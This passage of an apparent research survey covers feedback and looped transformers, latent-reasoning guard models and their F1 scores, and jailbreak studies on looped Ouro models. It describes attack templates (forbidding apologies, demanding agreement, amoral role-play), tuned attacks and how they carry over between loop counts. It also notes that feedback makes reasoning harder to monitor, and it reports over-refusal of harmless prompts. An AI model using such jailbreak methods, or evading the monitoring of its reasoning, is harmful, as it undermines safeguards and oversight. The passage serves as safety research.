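In one test, a model had to follow 100 simple program statements that changed the values of three variables. The Feedback Transformer got 99.1% right and an ordinary transformer 33.7%. Doubling the ordinary model from four layers to eight raised its score only to 47.4%. An ordinary transformer needs a higher layer for each successive update, so it eventually runs out of layers. The Feedback Transformer is slow to train, as is any model with such links that is trained one token at a time.

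Tang and Lu add several links to a model that is already trained. If a link runs from a later layer s to an earlier layer l, then

h(t, l) = ordinary output of layer l + α·D(h(t−1, s))

where D is a trained linear map and α sets the strength of the link. Their 16-layer model has 15 links, including ones from layers 6, 8 and 10 to layer 0. To speed up training, they process tokens in groups, usually of four, and each link then reaches back four tokens instead of one. A training step still took more than four times as long as usual.

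The links raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 36.1% to 45.8% on arithmetic and from 15.9% to 20.3% on school mathematics without written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 100% on judging whether a row of digits contains an odd number of ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 0.9 percentage points on school mathematics. Strong links with groups of eight or more lowered a small Llama model's accuracy on the odd-or-even task from 93% to about 51%, which is close to guessing.

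### Keeping training parallel

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, has one link, from the top layer of each token to the input of the next:

input(t) = W·h(t−1, L) ⊙ σ(G·e(t))

Here e(t) is the list of numbers that represents the current word, W and G are trained matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. W transforms the previous token's final state, and the current word sets a gate that scales each number in the transformed state. If W turns that state into (2, −1) and the gate is (0.9, 0.1), the new input is (1.8, −0.1).

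Wang and colleagues keep training parallel by running the model over the whole text more than once. After an ordinary first pass, they shift every top-layer state one position to the right, merge it with the next token, and process all the tokens at once again. Each further pass carries the feedback one more token. They use extra passes only in the last quarter of training.

A model trained with at most two feedback passes became unstable when run for more. Using three passes in just 3% of training batches kept it stable for at least 30 passes. Looped models have a similar weakness when run for more loops than in training, and more varied training helps them too.

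*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) introduces LIFT, a design that avoids most of the repeated passes. LIFT feeds back the model's probabilities for the 1,024 most likely next tokens. After "How do I kill a", for example, it could pass on that "process", "wasp" and "person" were all plausible, whereas the next word in the text shows only one of them. During most of training, a separate teacher model supplies these probabilities for the whole text in advance. For the last tenth, LIFT uses its own probabilities.

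A two-layer LIFT model was always right in a test of tracking five objects through 12 successive reorderings, while its teacher, an ordinary two-layer transformer, scored only 3%. The link evidently gave LIFT an ability it couldn't simply have copied from the teacher. But LIFT trained this way failed on sequences longer than those in training.

### Which layers are worth linking

Attention Latent Feedback, by Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), lets the model choose among layers. It treats the attention step and the feedforward step of each layer as separate sublayers. Sublayer l receives

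(1 − ρ)·x(t, l) + ρ·[sum over i ≥ l of β(i)·M(i)·v(t−1, i)]

where x is its ordinary input and v(t−1, i) is the output of sublayer i at the previous token. M(i) is a small trained map, the weights β add up to 1 and depend on the content, and ρ is the learned share of feedback. The full design also adjusts the size of the sum and adds the previous token's final state to the input. Training uses two parallel passes in the last quarter.

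In a model with 4 billion weights, this raised average accuracy over 17 tasks from 45.1% to 47.0%. The full-bandwidth design reached 46.3%. The average gain was 3.1 percentage points in mathematics and 2.6 in reading comprehension, but 1.1 in commonsense reasoning and 0.8 in knowledge.

The model mostly used feedback from the sublayer at the same depth and the next three up, a distance of about two layers. Restricting feedback to those four sublayers kept 89% to 94% of the improvement in text prediction. *T^2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found that linking a small group of middle layers often worked better than linking the top to the bottom. When such a link was added to a trained 1.7-billion-parameter model, which was then trained briefly on mathematics, the model solved 39.9% of the GSM8K school problems, compared with 35.8% for the same model trained without the link.

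These results only partly fit the comparison with the brain. The useful signal seems to come more from layers slightly above the one receiving it than from the top layers, where the interpretation is finished. This is closer to feedback between neighbouring visual areas than to feedback from prefrontal cortex.

### Gains at equal training computation

The links add little computation when a model generates text, but the extra training passes add a lot. Tirosh and colleagues therefore compared models with 135 million weights after equal training computation. The arithmetic column shows how poorly each model predicts the right answer, so lower is better there too.

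| Model | Perplexity | Arithmetic error | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 18.02 | 2.30 | 38.1% |
| LIFT | 18.04 | 2.18 | 38.0% |
| T²MLR | 19.92 | 2.27 | 36.5% |
| Full-bandwidth design | 18.58 | 2.25 | 37.6% |

All three feedback designs did better than the ordinary model on arithmetic, but none did better on the other two measures. Tirosh and colleagues had to build their own version of the full-bandwidth design, which might not match the original. They did find that LIFT outperformed an ordinary model at 1 billion weights, with a perplexity of 18.81 against 19.17. That comparison counts the compute used to run the teacher but apparently not the compute used to train it.

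Other results are more favourable. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, which took 1.28 times as much computation as ordinary training on the same text. After further training to follow instructions, it solved 71.0% of GSM8K problems with feedback and 67.9% without it. An ordinary model trained on a trillion tokens, with about twice the computation of the feedback model, solved 70.1% but did better on both programming tests. Xiong and colleagues estimate that an ordinary model of the same size needs about 10% more training computation to predict text as well as theirs, though a larger ordinary model could use the extra computation about equally well.

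The evidence for a benefit beyond extra computation is strongest for arithmetic and keeping track of changes. It is weak for general language ability, and Wang and colleagues found little difference on tests of instruction following and creative writing.

### A last clause that changes the first

The request "Tell me how to kill the children but leave the parent process running" is an ordinary technical question, because in computing a program's "children" are other programs it has started. But until the word "process", it reads like a request for help with murder.

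Suppose a 32-layer model identifies the computing sense of "process" at layer 20 of that token. In an ordinary transformer, that result is first available to the next word, "running", at layer 21, which leaves 12 layers to reinterpret "kill" and "children", judge the request and prepare a reply. A link from layer 20 of each token to layer 5 of the next would make the result available from layer 6 of "running", leaving 27 layers. The same applies when the last clause makes a request harmful, as in "Write a kind message to my grandmother and get her to tell me her bank PIN".

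The link could also make the safety judgment less reliable. At "children", the late layers may represent the request as violent, and the link would carry that reading into the early layers at "but" and "leave". If the signal is strong, the model might keep representing the request as violent after "process" has ruled that reading out, much as people keep an earlier interpretation in perceptual hysteresis. A model can learn to weaken the feedback when new words contradict it, but only if its training rewards this.

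### Which tokens feedback can revise

Feedback to the next token never changes the hidden states of earlier tokens. The state of "children" depends only on the words up to that point, because the feedback it receives comes from the word before. It is therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to mention a process or a school. If that state is misleading, the model has to correct for it at later tokens. This may be enough, since the model starts its reply only after the end of the prompt.

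A second pass over the prompt doesn't necessarily change this. The full-bandwidth transformer can make one, but it merges "children" with the first-pass state of "the", which contains nothing about "process". Attention in the second pass still reads only earlier tokens, as in a looped model.

The attention mask matters here because it stops tokens from reading later ones. If a second pass dropped the mask within the prompt, "children" could read "process", and the state at "children" could change. Contextual Feedback Loops could have the same effect without a new mask if the model computed z at the end of the prompt and sent it back to every token.

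Neither method would reveal the model's answer in advance, because the whole prompt is available before the model replies. But in ordinary training the model has to predict every word of a text, and access to later words would show it the words it is supposed to predict. Developers would therefore have to train such a model to predict only what comes after the prompt. A user can get part of the benefit from an ordinary transformer by writing the request twice, since the model can then use "process" from the first copy when it interprets "children" in the second.

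The timing of feedback also matters. In the mode that uses the least compute, the full-bandwidth transformer processes the prompt without feedback and uses the link only while generating its reply. The link therefore doesn't affect the first word, and the first few words can determine whether the reply is a refusal. Running a second pass over the prompt raised the GSM8K score only from 71.0% to 71.8%, but the benefit for safety could be larger. When Li and Harris restored skipped layers in a Llama model, unsafe answers fell far more if the layers were restored while the model processed the prompt than while it generated the answer.

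### From reasoning tasks to safety judgments

The designs in this section were tested on reasoning, text prediction and general knowledge, although some guard models that feed hidden states back are trained for moderation. Tracking variables over 100 statements requires many updates in a fixed order, while deciding what "kill the children" means may take only a few, so success at the first is weak evidence about the second. The gains in reading comprehension are more relevant, because those tasks also require a model to combine information from different parts of a text. But these gains are small, and the texts are not written to look harmful or to hide harm.

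Wang and colleagues raise one safety concern, that feedback makes written reasoning harder to monitor. More computation can happen between written steps, and before instruction training their model often wrote shorter reasoning with the link on. They suggest monitoring hidden states with probes instead. But Wang, Wei and colleagues found that probes on ordinary models can mistake alarming phrasing for harm.

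The full-bandwidth transformer would be fairly easy to test directly for safety effects, because the same weights can run without feedback, with feedback only while writing the response, or with a second pass over the prompt as well. Researchers could compare these three modes on matched pairs such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person", placing the words that show whether the request is harmful early in some versions and late in others. If the links solve a timing problem, they should widen the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless requests mainly when those words come late.

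## Guard models that reason in hidden states

A guard model labels another model's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Several guards from 2026 feed their hidden states back to the first layer before giving a verdict, so they are the most direct tests of whether feedback helps a model classify harm. They are about as accurate as guards that write out their reasoning, and much faster. It is less clear that either kind of reasoning improves on an immediate verdict.

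### From written reasoning to latent steps

Most of these guards build on earlier work on guards that write out their reasoning. For *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 127,000 moderation examples with their correct labels and had it write reasoning that led to each label. They then trained Llama models to write similar reasoning before each verdict.

Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, used the same examples to train CoLaGuard, which replaces the writing with six latent steps:

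1. They train a Llama model with 8 billion weights to write the reasoning and then a verdict on both the prompt and the answer.
2. They delete the first written step from each example and put a latent step in its place. The model still has to write the remaining steps and the verdict.
3. They replace one more written step at each stage, up to six. About 80% of the examples have at most six.
4. They delete any reasoning text that is left, so that the verdict directly follows the latent steps.

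Training scores only the remaining text and the verdict, not the latent steps, so the model can use those steps for anything that improves the output that follows.

The simplest latent step, from a design called Coconut, feeds the last layer's hidden state straight into the first layer. But the first layer learned to read word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words, and a last-layer state can look quite different. CoLaGuard therefore blends the two:

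input = α·h + (1 − α)·e

Here h is the last-layer state at the previous position, and e is the average embedding of the likely next words, weighted by their probabilities. The share α falls from 1 to 0.6 early in the latent training. A small trained network then adjusts the blend before it enters the first layer.

Suppose h is (2, −1), and the model gives a probability of 0.8 to a word with the embedding (1, 0) and 0.2 to one with (0, 1). Then e is (0.8, 0.2), and with α = 0.6 the blend is (1.52, −0.52).

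Each latent step occupies a new position after the text, so the model passes feedback to the next token rather than looping over the same tokens.

### CoLaGuard's scores

The usual score for guards is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A guard that flags 90 of 100 harmful prompts and 60 harmless ones has a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 90/150 = 0.6, so its F1 is 0.72. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over several test sets, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Sai and colleagues used five test sets of prompts and five of answers.

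| Guard | Reasoning | Prompts | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | none | 79.94 | 71.15 | 75.55 |
| WildGuard (7B) | none | 84.02 | 81.00 | 82.51 |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | written | 84.40 | 83.13 | 83.77 |
| CoLaGuard (8B) | six latent steps | 84.23 | 83.33 | 83.78 |

CoLaGuard scored 8.24 points higher than Llama Guard 3 and the same as GuardReasoner. It took 342 milliseconds per query, which was 12.9 times faster than GuardReasoner (4,408 milliseconds) but slower than Llama Guard 3 (111 milliseconds).

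CoLaGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3 is weak evidence that latent steps help, because WildGuard also gives verdicts without reasoning and scored only 0.21 points below CoLaGuard on prompts, though the gap on answers was 2.33 points. Weighting the test sets by size widens these gaps to 2.1 and 3.6 points, but CoLaGuard trained on three other collections in addition to WildGuard's examples, and the extra data could account for some of the difference.

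Two of the prompt scores for Llama Guard 3 also seem to come from the wrong columns of an earlier table. Sai and colleagues list 99.50 on the Aegis set and 68.47 on WildGuard's test set. In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 71.93 on Aegis, 76.56 on WildGuard's test set, and 99.50 on a different set. With the *REALGUARD* figures for Aegis and WildGuard, CoLaGuard's lead would be about 10 points.

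CoLaGuard didn't always match GuardReasoner on disguised requests. On 2,210 examples from WildJailbreak, CoLaGuard's F1 was 88.47 and GuardReasoner's was 96.60. On the disguised prompts in WildGuard's test set, CoLaGuard was slightly ahead, with 86.53 against 85.32.

### What the latent steps contribute

Sai and colleagues ran the trained CoLaGuard with fewer latent steps. Its average score was 80.92 with none, 82.31 with two, 82.43 with four and 83.78 with six. It therefore beat Llama Guard 3 by 5.37 points without any latent steps, and using six added another 2.86. That 2.86 may overstate the benefit of latent steps, because CoLaGuard had learned to rely on six, just as Ouro learned to rely on four loops. A guard trained from the start to answer without latent steps might score above 80.92.

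A guard model only classifies, so this gain must come from recognizing harm better or from turning that recognition into the right label more reliably, not from stronger refusal.

The way the states return to the first layer also matters. A guard with six plain Coconut steps scored 81.82. Its hidden states barely changed from step to step, and the average states for harmful and harmless examples were already apart at the first step. CoLaGuard's states changed more, and the two averages moved apart gradually. This fits the idea that the steps refine a judgment, but the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of averages, which can distort distances. Sai and colleagues say more causal tests are needed to establish what each step does.

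The RealGuard experiments include a better control. Liu and colleagues started from the trained 8-billion-parameter GuardReasoner and continued training it in four ways with matched settings. In the table, "refusals" means detecting whether an answer is a refusal. The table's scores are weighted by test-set size, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Further training | Prompts | Refusals | Answers | Average |
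|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GuardReasoner) | 80.98 | 89.90 | 80.98 | 83.95 |
| Labels only | 81.56 | 87.41 | 79.87 | 82.95 |
| Written reasoning | 80.49 | 89.51 | 80.83 | 83.61 |
| Latent steps, introduced at once | 81.09 | 89.55 | 81.28 | 83.97 |
| Latent steps, introduced in stages | 83.64 | 90.19 | 81.22 | 85.02 |

The guard trained with staged latent steps scored 2.07 points higher than the one trained on labels alone, which is the best evidence so far that feeding hidden states back helps a model classify harm. But the label-only guard scored a point lower than the model it started from, so the gap may partly come from training a model to stop reasoning in writing after it had learned to. Each control was also run only once. Qwen3Guard, an unrelated single-pass guard with half as many weights, reached 84.52 with the better of its two settings, close to RealGuard's average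 of 84.91 over three runs.

RealGuard stops reasoning when the probability of an end-of-reasoning marker, checked after each step, passes 0.7, or after six steps. The 8-billion-parameter version used 1.61 steps on average. It used 3.11 on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful prompts, but only 1.06 on WildGuard's test set, which includes disguised attacks. The 3-billion-parameter version did best on SimpleSafetyTests with just one step, but averaged 4.13 under this rule. Like Ouro's exit gate, the rule doesn't reliably use more computation on harder judgments.

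### Two readings in a single pass

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, which uses latent reasoning without feedback. It adds 32 learned tokens after the prompt: eight for the most plausible harmless reading, eight for the most plausible harmful one, and 16 for comparing them. For "How do I kill a Python process?", the first eight would ideally represent stopping a program and the next eight an act of violence.

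The model processes all 32 tokens in one ordinary pass, so LR-Guard gains room for computation without gaining depth.

The training material comes from ARBITER, an earlier guard by the same researchers that writes out both readings and compares them. Training makes LR-Guard's hidden states more similar to ARBITER's at the matching stage of reasoning. It also teaches LR-Guard to reconstruct ARBITER's text from those states, so that an operator can ask for an explanation later.

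Islam and colleagues trained a version of LR-Guard on each of three datasets and tested each version on all three. LR-Guard had a higher F1 than ARBITER in six of the nine tests, and gave its full output 19.4 times faster when handling one prompt at a time. On XSTest, it wrongly flagged 10 of the 250 safe prompts and missed 9 of the 200 unsafe ones, while ARBITER wrongly flagged 12 and missed 6. Both XSTest differences are small enough to be due to chance.

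The researchers mention implicit intent as a reason for weighing two readings, but none of their tests isolates it. XSTest consists mostly of harmless requests that look harmful, and comparing two readings of a request like the one about the locked phone can't reveal who is asking.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the hidden states of the 32 tokens with those from a different prompt. This generally lowered the probability of the correct verdict when the prompts had opposite labels and raised it on average when they had the same label, which shows that the tokens influence the verdict. But the researchers swapped all 32 together, so the result doesn't show that one group of tokens encodes a harmless reading of the prompt and another a harmful one. They also didn't train a version without the extra tokens, which would show how much the tokens improve accuracy.

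### A small encoder that doesn't reason

Na (2026) argues against reasoning guards in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, using LeanGuard, a model with only 395 million weights. LeanGuard is a bidirectional encoder, a transformer in which every token can use information from every other token, including later ones. It can therefore interpret "kill" in light of a later "process" within a single pass, which a left-to-right model cannot do however many times it loops. An encoder can work this way because it only labels finished text and never has to predict the next word.

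LeanGuard, which was trained on GuardReasoner's examples with the reasoning removed, had an average F1 of 82.90. In Na's comparison, GuardReasoner scored 82.05 with about a billion weights and 82.50 with 3 billion. LeanGuard's advantage might come from its newer pretraining or from processing text in both directions, and Na doesn't separate their effects.

In the controlled comparison, Na trained one Llama model with 1.24 billion weights on the same examples with and without the written reasoning, three times each. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. With T5, a smaller model of a different design, reasoning lowered the score from 80.02 to 72.97, though Na suspects this partly reflects how such models generate text.

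Na then had a reasoning guard write its reasoning several times for each input. The majority verdict differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. A probe on the hidden states also gave a confidence in harm of about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. Na concludes that the verdict is mostly settled before the guard writes its reasoning, and that the reasoning justifies that verdict.

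A stable verdict doesn't prove that, however, because a model may need to do the computation even if it reaches the same verdict every time. The probe is better evidence, but its average could stay flat even if individual cases moved in opposite directions.

Cutting the reasoning short is a more direct test. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) asked for a verdict after every word of a Llama model's reasoning. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%, so written reasoning can evidently change a verdict for the worse. The probability also rose on average across harmless inputs that models ended up flagging, although selecting only those errors makes a rise more likely. Chegini and colleagues hadn't trained the Llama model as a guard, so Na could still be right about models trained as guards.

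### Easy benchmarks or a simple task

Na offers two explanations for LeanGuard's success. Current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, or moderation may not need reasoning. A single direction in the encoder's hidden states separated harmful from harmless examples with an AUROC of 0.926, which supports the second explanation. But this result comes from the same benchmarks, most of which consist of short texts or have the decisive words near the start, so it can't distinguish a simple task from an easy sample of a hard one.

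Guards still make errors on these benchmarks. On SafeRLHF, a set of answers, the best guard in the RealGuard comparison had an F1 of only 72.49. Some of the errors probably reflect disagreement about which content counts as unsafe. Qwen3Guard has a strict setting and a loose one that flags fewer prompts. Switching the 8-billion-parameter version from strict to loose raised its F1 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, from 68.54 to 82.67 but lowered it on Aegis from 91.58 to 76.19.

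The model's weights were the same in both settings, so neither change came from understanding the prompts better. Both changes were several times larger than the two points that staged latent steps gained over labels alone. If the test sets differ this much in how they label borderline content, averaging their scores could easily hide a real improvement on ambiguous requests.

The simplicity of the task is a good explanation for the results on plainly harmful and plainly harmless prompts, which one pass can usually tell apart. For ambiguous prompts, the limits of the benchmarks may be a better explanation, because they contain few such prompts and don't report results on them separately. Na expects reasoning to help when a safety policy has several steps or rules that combine, but didn't test such policies. Running the same-model comparison on such policies would help decide between the two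 explanations.

### How far written reasoning helps

Any depth-based method has to outperform written reasoning, because written reasoning also carries late conclusions back to the early layers and needs no new architecture. Its results on safety judgments are mixed. GuardReasoner (Liu et al.) reports that asking GPT-4o to reason first raised its weighted F1 on harmful prompts from 70.00 to 78.00, but the same request raised GPT-4's only from 76.61 to 76.92.

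Results for trained guards also depend on the training method. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) compared guards with the same base model and training data, and found that reasoning guards improved quickly up to about 2,500 examples and gained little beyond 5,000. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) describe that study as showing that reasoning improves generalisation and makes better use of limited data. But in their own experiments with ARBITER, with ordinary training, writing out two readings lowered the F1 for prompts in eight of nine tests compared with no reasoning.

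They suspect that ordinary training gives the verdict too little weight, since it averages the error over every token and the verdict is only a few tokens long. When they averaged the error separately for the reasoning, the verdict and other parts of the output, ARBITER beat the guard without reasoning in eight of nine tests. But they didn't train a guard without reasoning this way, so the improvement may come from the training method alone. The same problem could affect comparisons with latent steps, which replace written text and so make the verdict a larger share of the tokens scored in training. This might explain some of RealGuard's 1.41-point lead over further training on written reasoning.

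Reasoning seems to make guards miss more harmful inputs when false alarms have to be rare. A guard estimates the probability that each input is harmful, and an operator can set the threshold so that the guard flags at most 1% of harmless inputs. At that setting, Chegini and colleagues found that a fine-tuned Llama guard caught 40.0% of harmful inputs without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning raised overall accuracy. Na found a similar gap between LeanGuard (44.8%) and a reasoning guard (10.1%).

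If Chegini and colleagues' guard screened 10,000 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones, with 100 false alarms allowed, it would catch 40 of the harmful prompts without reasoning and about 14 with it. This seems to happen because reasoning pushes the guard's probabilities towards 0 or 1. Wrong flags then look as certain as right ones, and no threshold can separate them. Combining the scores from both modes recovered most of the advantages of each.

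Latent steps might have the same weakness, because feedback can strengthen a wrong first guess as well as a right one. The published tests of CoLaGuard, RealGuard and LR-Guard don't measure recall at a fixed, low rate of false alarms, so we don't know whether latent steps have this problem.

Written reasoning may be more useful for assistants than for guards, because an assistant can use it to work out a safe and useful reply, while a guard only has to choose a label. In *Thinking Twice Makes Large Language Models Safer and More Helpful*, Mou, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to reflect on safety in writing and correct themselves before answering. They report that this balanced safety and helpfulness better than other reasoning-based training methods did.

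## Attacks across loop counts and training that covers every loop count

Most of the results on Ouro and Huginn so far come from requests in plain words. People who expect a refusal often disguise their requests, and two papers from October 2026 seem to reach different conclusions about how the number of loops affects safety in that case. Azizi and colleagues found that running fewer loops makes a model less safe, with or without a disguise. In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang and colleagues found that attacks often succeed more with more loops. The two groups largely agree on plain prompts, and their disagreement about disguised ones comes partly from how they built the attacks and scored the answers.

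### Plain and disguised prompts

Wang and colleagues tested both sizes of the base Ouro model on four collections of harmful requests: AdvBench, HarmBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. They disguised the requests with three automated methods, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, which search for a prompt that draws a harmful answer from a particular model. They ran each search against Ouro with one, two, three and four loops, then tried every resulting prompt at all four loop counts, for a total of 192 settings per model. The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful answer from the models as released.

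| Model | Prompts | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B base | plain | 25.9 | 39.3 | 26.9 | 24.4 |
| | disguised | 29.9 | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| 2.6B base | plain | 41.1 | 21.7 | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| | disguised | 48.1 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 71.5 |

Wang and colleagues describe the plain results as falling with more loops, in line with what Zhu and colleagues reported. But the smaller model is hardly safer with four loops than with one, and the larger model is safest with two.

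These figures are closer to those of Azizi and colleagues than they first appear. From two loops to four, the smaller model's harmful answers to plain prompts fell by 15 percentage points here and by 16 in their basic test. In both papers, the larger base model improved sharply with the second loop and got slightly worse with the third. The main difference is the smaller model's low rate of harmful answers with one loop here. Azizi and colleagues discarded 41.5% of its one-loop answers to harmful prompts as broken text. Wang and colleagues describe no such filter and told their classifier not to count vague answers as harmful, so a model can look safe in their test because it writes badly.

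Bad writing could also explain why attacks rarely succeed with one loop. But from two loops to four, the smaller model's harmful rate fell by 15 points on plain prompts and rose by 12 on disguised ones. Better writing can't easily explain this difference, because it should raise both rates. The difference suggests that later loops can weaken a model's resistance to attack. The larger model doesn't show this effect, since its rate on disguised prompts stays about level from the second loop on.

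The mixture of attacks may account for some of the rise in the smaller model. Each figure for disguised prompts averages over attacks built for all four loop counts, and attacks usually work best at the loop count they targeted. If Ouro behaves similarly with three and four loops, attacks built for either count will suit both. The model would then face two sets of well-suited attacks at three or four loops, compared with one at two loops. A fairer comparison would test each loop count with only the attacks built for it.

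### Ready-made templates

Azizi and colleagues used simpler disguises, wrapping every request in one of three fixed templates without tuning the wording to the model. In one template they told the model not to open with an apology or a refusal, in another they told it to begin by agreeing, and in the third they asked it to speak as a fictional character without morals.

With all four loops, the role-play template raised the larger reasoning model's harmful compliance from 8.0% to 71.7%. Running one loop without the template raised it to 44.7%, and combining the two raised it to 83.0%. The two effects add only partly, although Azizi and colleagues describe them as additive. Running one loop instead of four added 37 points on plain prompts but only 11 on role-play prompts, most of which already succeeded with four loops. The refusal gap fell from 0.820 to 0.263 with the template alone and to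 0.052 with both, when the model barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

The weaker templates matter more to an operator who wants to halve the loop count, because a test on plain prompts alone would have missed most of the increase in this model's harmful compliance. With two loops instead of four, compliance rose only from 8.0% to 9.0% on plain prompts, but it rose from 11.0% to 26.0% under the template that forbids apologies and from 29.8% to 46.2% under the one that demands agreement.

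So more loops helped against ready-made templates, while Wang and colleagues found that tuned attacks succeeded more often with more loops. The difference between base and reasoning models can't fully explain this, because Azizi and colleagues also tried two of the templates on the smaller base model. With the role-play template, that model gave harmful help 70.1% of the time with four loops and 72.1% at the worst loop count. With the template that forbids apologies, the figures were 14.6% and 35.4%.

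Tuning is a more likely cause. A search against a model with four loops can exploit whatever those loops compute, including a better ability to follow elaborate instructions, while a fixed template can't adapt to the model. The latent-step models that Chen and colleagues tested on school mathematics also did badly against tuned attacks, and all five text models fell to 4.2% accuracy or less. This is only weak evidence because those models don't loop.

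### Attacks that carry over between loop counts

Changing the loop count gives an operator little protection against attacks. Averaged over the three methods, attacks on the released smaller model succeeded 62% of the time at the loop count they targeted and 47% at other loop counts. For the larger model, the figures were 73% and 63%.

The probable reason is that Ouro's loops share all their layers. *NEO-KD* (2023) describes the same problem in image networks that can answer from several depths, where an attack on one exit also damages the others because the exits share layers.

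Wang and colleagues also report a case in which attacks built for a different loop count succeeded more often than matched ones. After preference training, the larger model, running three loops, gave harmful answers to 66.24% of attacks built for two loops and 63.18% of attacks built for three. However, Wang and colleagues built one collection of attacks per model size, apparently against the released model, and reused it after training had changed the weights. Neither set was therefore tuned to the model it was attacking, so the three-point difference is weak evidence that mismatched attacks work better. The averages for the released models are better evidence that attacks carry over between loop counts.

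An attacker can also try all four versions of a prompt. At least one version succeeded against the released smaller model in 74% to 90% of cases, depending on the method, and against the larger one in 81% to 98%. Some of this success comes from having four tries. Four independent attempts that each succeed half the time would succeed at least once in 94% of cases (1 − 0.5⁴), even if all four targeted the same loop count.

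### Safety training at one loop count

Developers usually train a model's safety behaviour at a single depth, and the training may not carry over to other depths. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) found this problem in models that read both images and text. When the language part of such a model received output from an earlier layer of the image encoder than in training, it was more likely to answer harmful text requests, even if the picture was harmless. Safety training on the earlier layer's output reduced the problem.

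Wang and colleagues applied ordinary safety training only to the fourth loop of the smaller Ouro. The model then gave harmful answers to 3.3% of disguised prompts with two loops, 28.8% with three and 42.5% with four. The figures for two and four loops are both misleading, so the increase is weaker evidence than it seems that more loops are dangerous.

The low attack success rate with two loops comes with this model's heavy over-refusal of harmless XSTest prompts at that count. The high rate with four loops may partly reflect the format of the training examples, which taught the model to draft an answer, check it, and then refuse where needed. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model with four loops summarises a plan for stealing health records, writes that the plan breaks its policy, and refuses. The classifier counted this as a successful attack. A draft can contain harmful content,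 but a response that then refuses isn't the same failure as one that goes on to help.

A single example can't show how often this happened, but the larger model's results suggest it was common. With four loops after the same training, that model gave harmful answers to 68.8% of plain prompts but only 43.7% of disguised ones. Attacks are unlikely to make a model safer. A simpler explanation is that plain requests more often trigger the draft-and-check routine, and the classifier then counts the draft. The rise with loop count in these retrained models is therefore weak evidence about looping itself.

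### Training at a randomly chosen loop

Azizi and colleagues trained the smaller base Ouro on short refusals instead. Their examples paired 1,200 harmful prompts with refusals, and they added 600 ordinary instructions and 600 solved mathematics problems. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added ones. The standard version of this training measures the model's error after the last loop. Their alternative picks a loop k from 1 to 4 at random for each example and measures the error there:

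loss = −log P(k)(target answer | prompt)

P(k) is the probability that the model gives the target answer after k loops. Over many examples, this amounts to training on the average error across all four loop counts. Training scores the output after the first loop on a quarter of the examples, so it penalizes a model that refuses only after its last loop.

| Training | Loops | Harmful compliance | Harmless prompts refused | Refusal gap |
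|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27.0% | 40.0% | 0.264 |
| | 2 | 23.6% | 15.1% | 0.565 |
| | 4 | 7.9% | 15.0% | 0.737 |
| Last loop only | 1 | 0.9% | 86.5% | 0.118 |
| | 2 | 1.2% | 44.9% | 0.539 |
| | 4 | 0.4% | 23.6% | 0.741 |
| Random loop | 1 | 0.8% | 58.5% | 0.399 |
| | 2 | 1.2% | 27.5% | 0.701 |
| | 4 | 1.5% | 17.6% | 0.797 |

Standard training and random-loop training both nearly eliminated harmful compliance at every loop count, but they differed in how many harmless requests the model then refused. With one loop, the model refused 86.5% of harmless requests after standard training and 58.5% after random-loop training. Random-loop training kept its advantage when Azizi and colleagues ran each kind of training three times. The refusal gap with one loop ranged from 0.024 to 0.118 after standard training and from 0.371 to 0.520 after random-loop training.

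A third version weighted each loop's output by how likely Ouro's exit gate was to stop there. When run with one loop, that model refused 92.6% of harmless prompts, so training on several loops isn't enough if the early ones get too little weight.

A model that refuses more than half of all harmless requests is still of little use, but the result with two loops is more practical. Compared with the released model, random-loop training cut harmful compliance from 23.6% to 1.2% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 15.1% to 27.5%. Azizi and colleagues also conclude that the method does not reduce mathematics accuracy with four loops. The first run matched the released model's 78.3%, but the average over three runs was 75.0%. That difference, four problems out of 120, is too small to show whether the method reduces accuracy.

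The improvement fits the earlier finding that the refusal direction has not settled after one loop, since the new training directly rewards refusal at that point. It also carried over to templates that were not in the training examples. At the worst loop count, harmful compliance under the role-play template fell from 72.1% to 23.3%. Standard training lowered it further, to 15.5%, but with four loops that model refused 53.8% of harmless role-play prompts, compared with 37.6% after random-loop training.

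On Huginn, random-loop training kept harmful compliance at or below 4.0% at all six loop counts tested, from 1 to 32, whereas standard training had left it at 19.4% with four loops. Huginn's refusal gap gives a less favourable picture:

| Huginn's loops | Last loop only | Random loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.194 | 0.003 |
| 2 | −0.050 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.453 | 0.379 |
| 8 | 0.523 | 0.458 |
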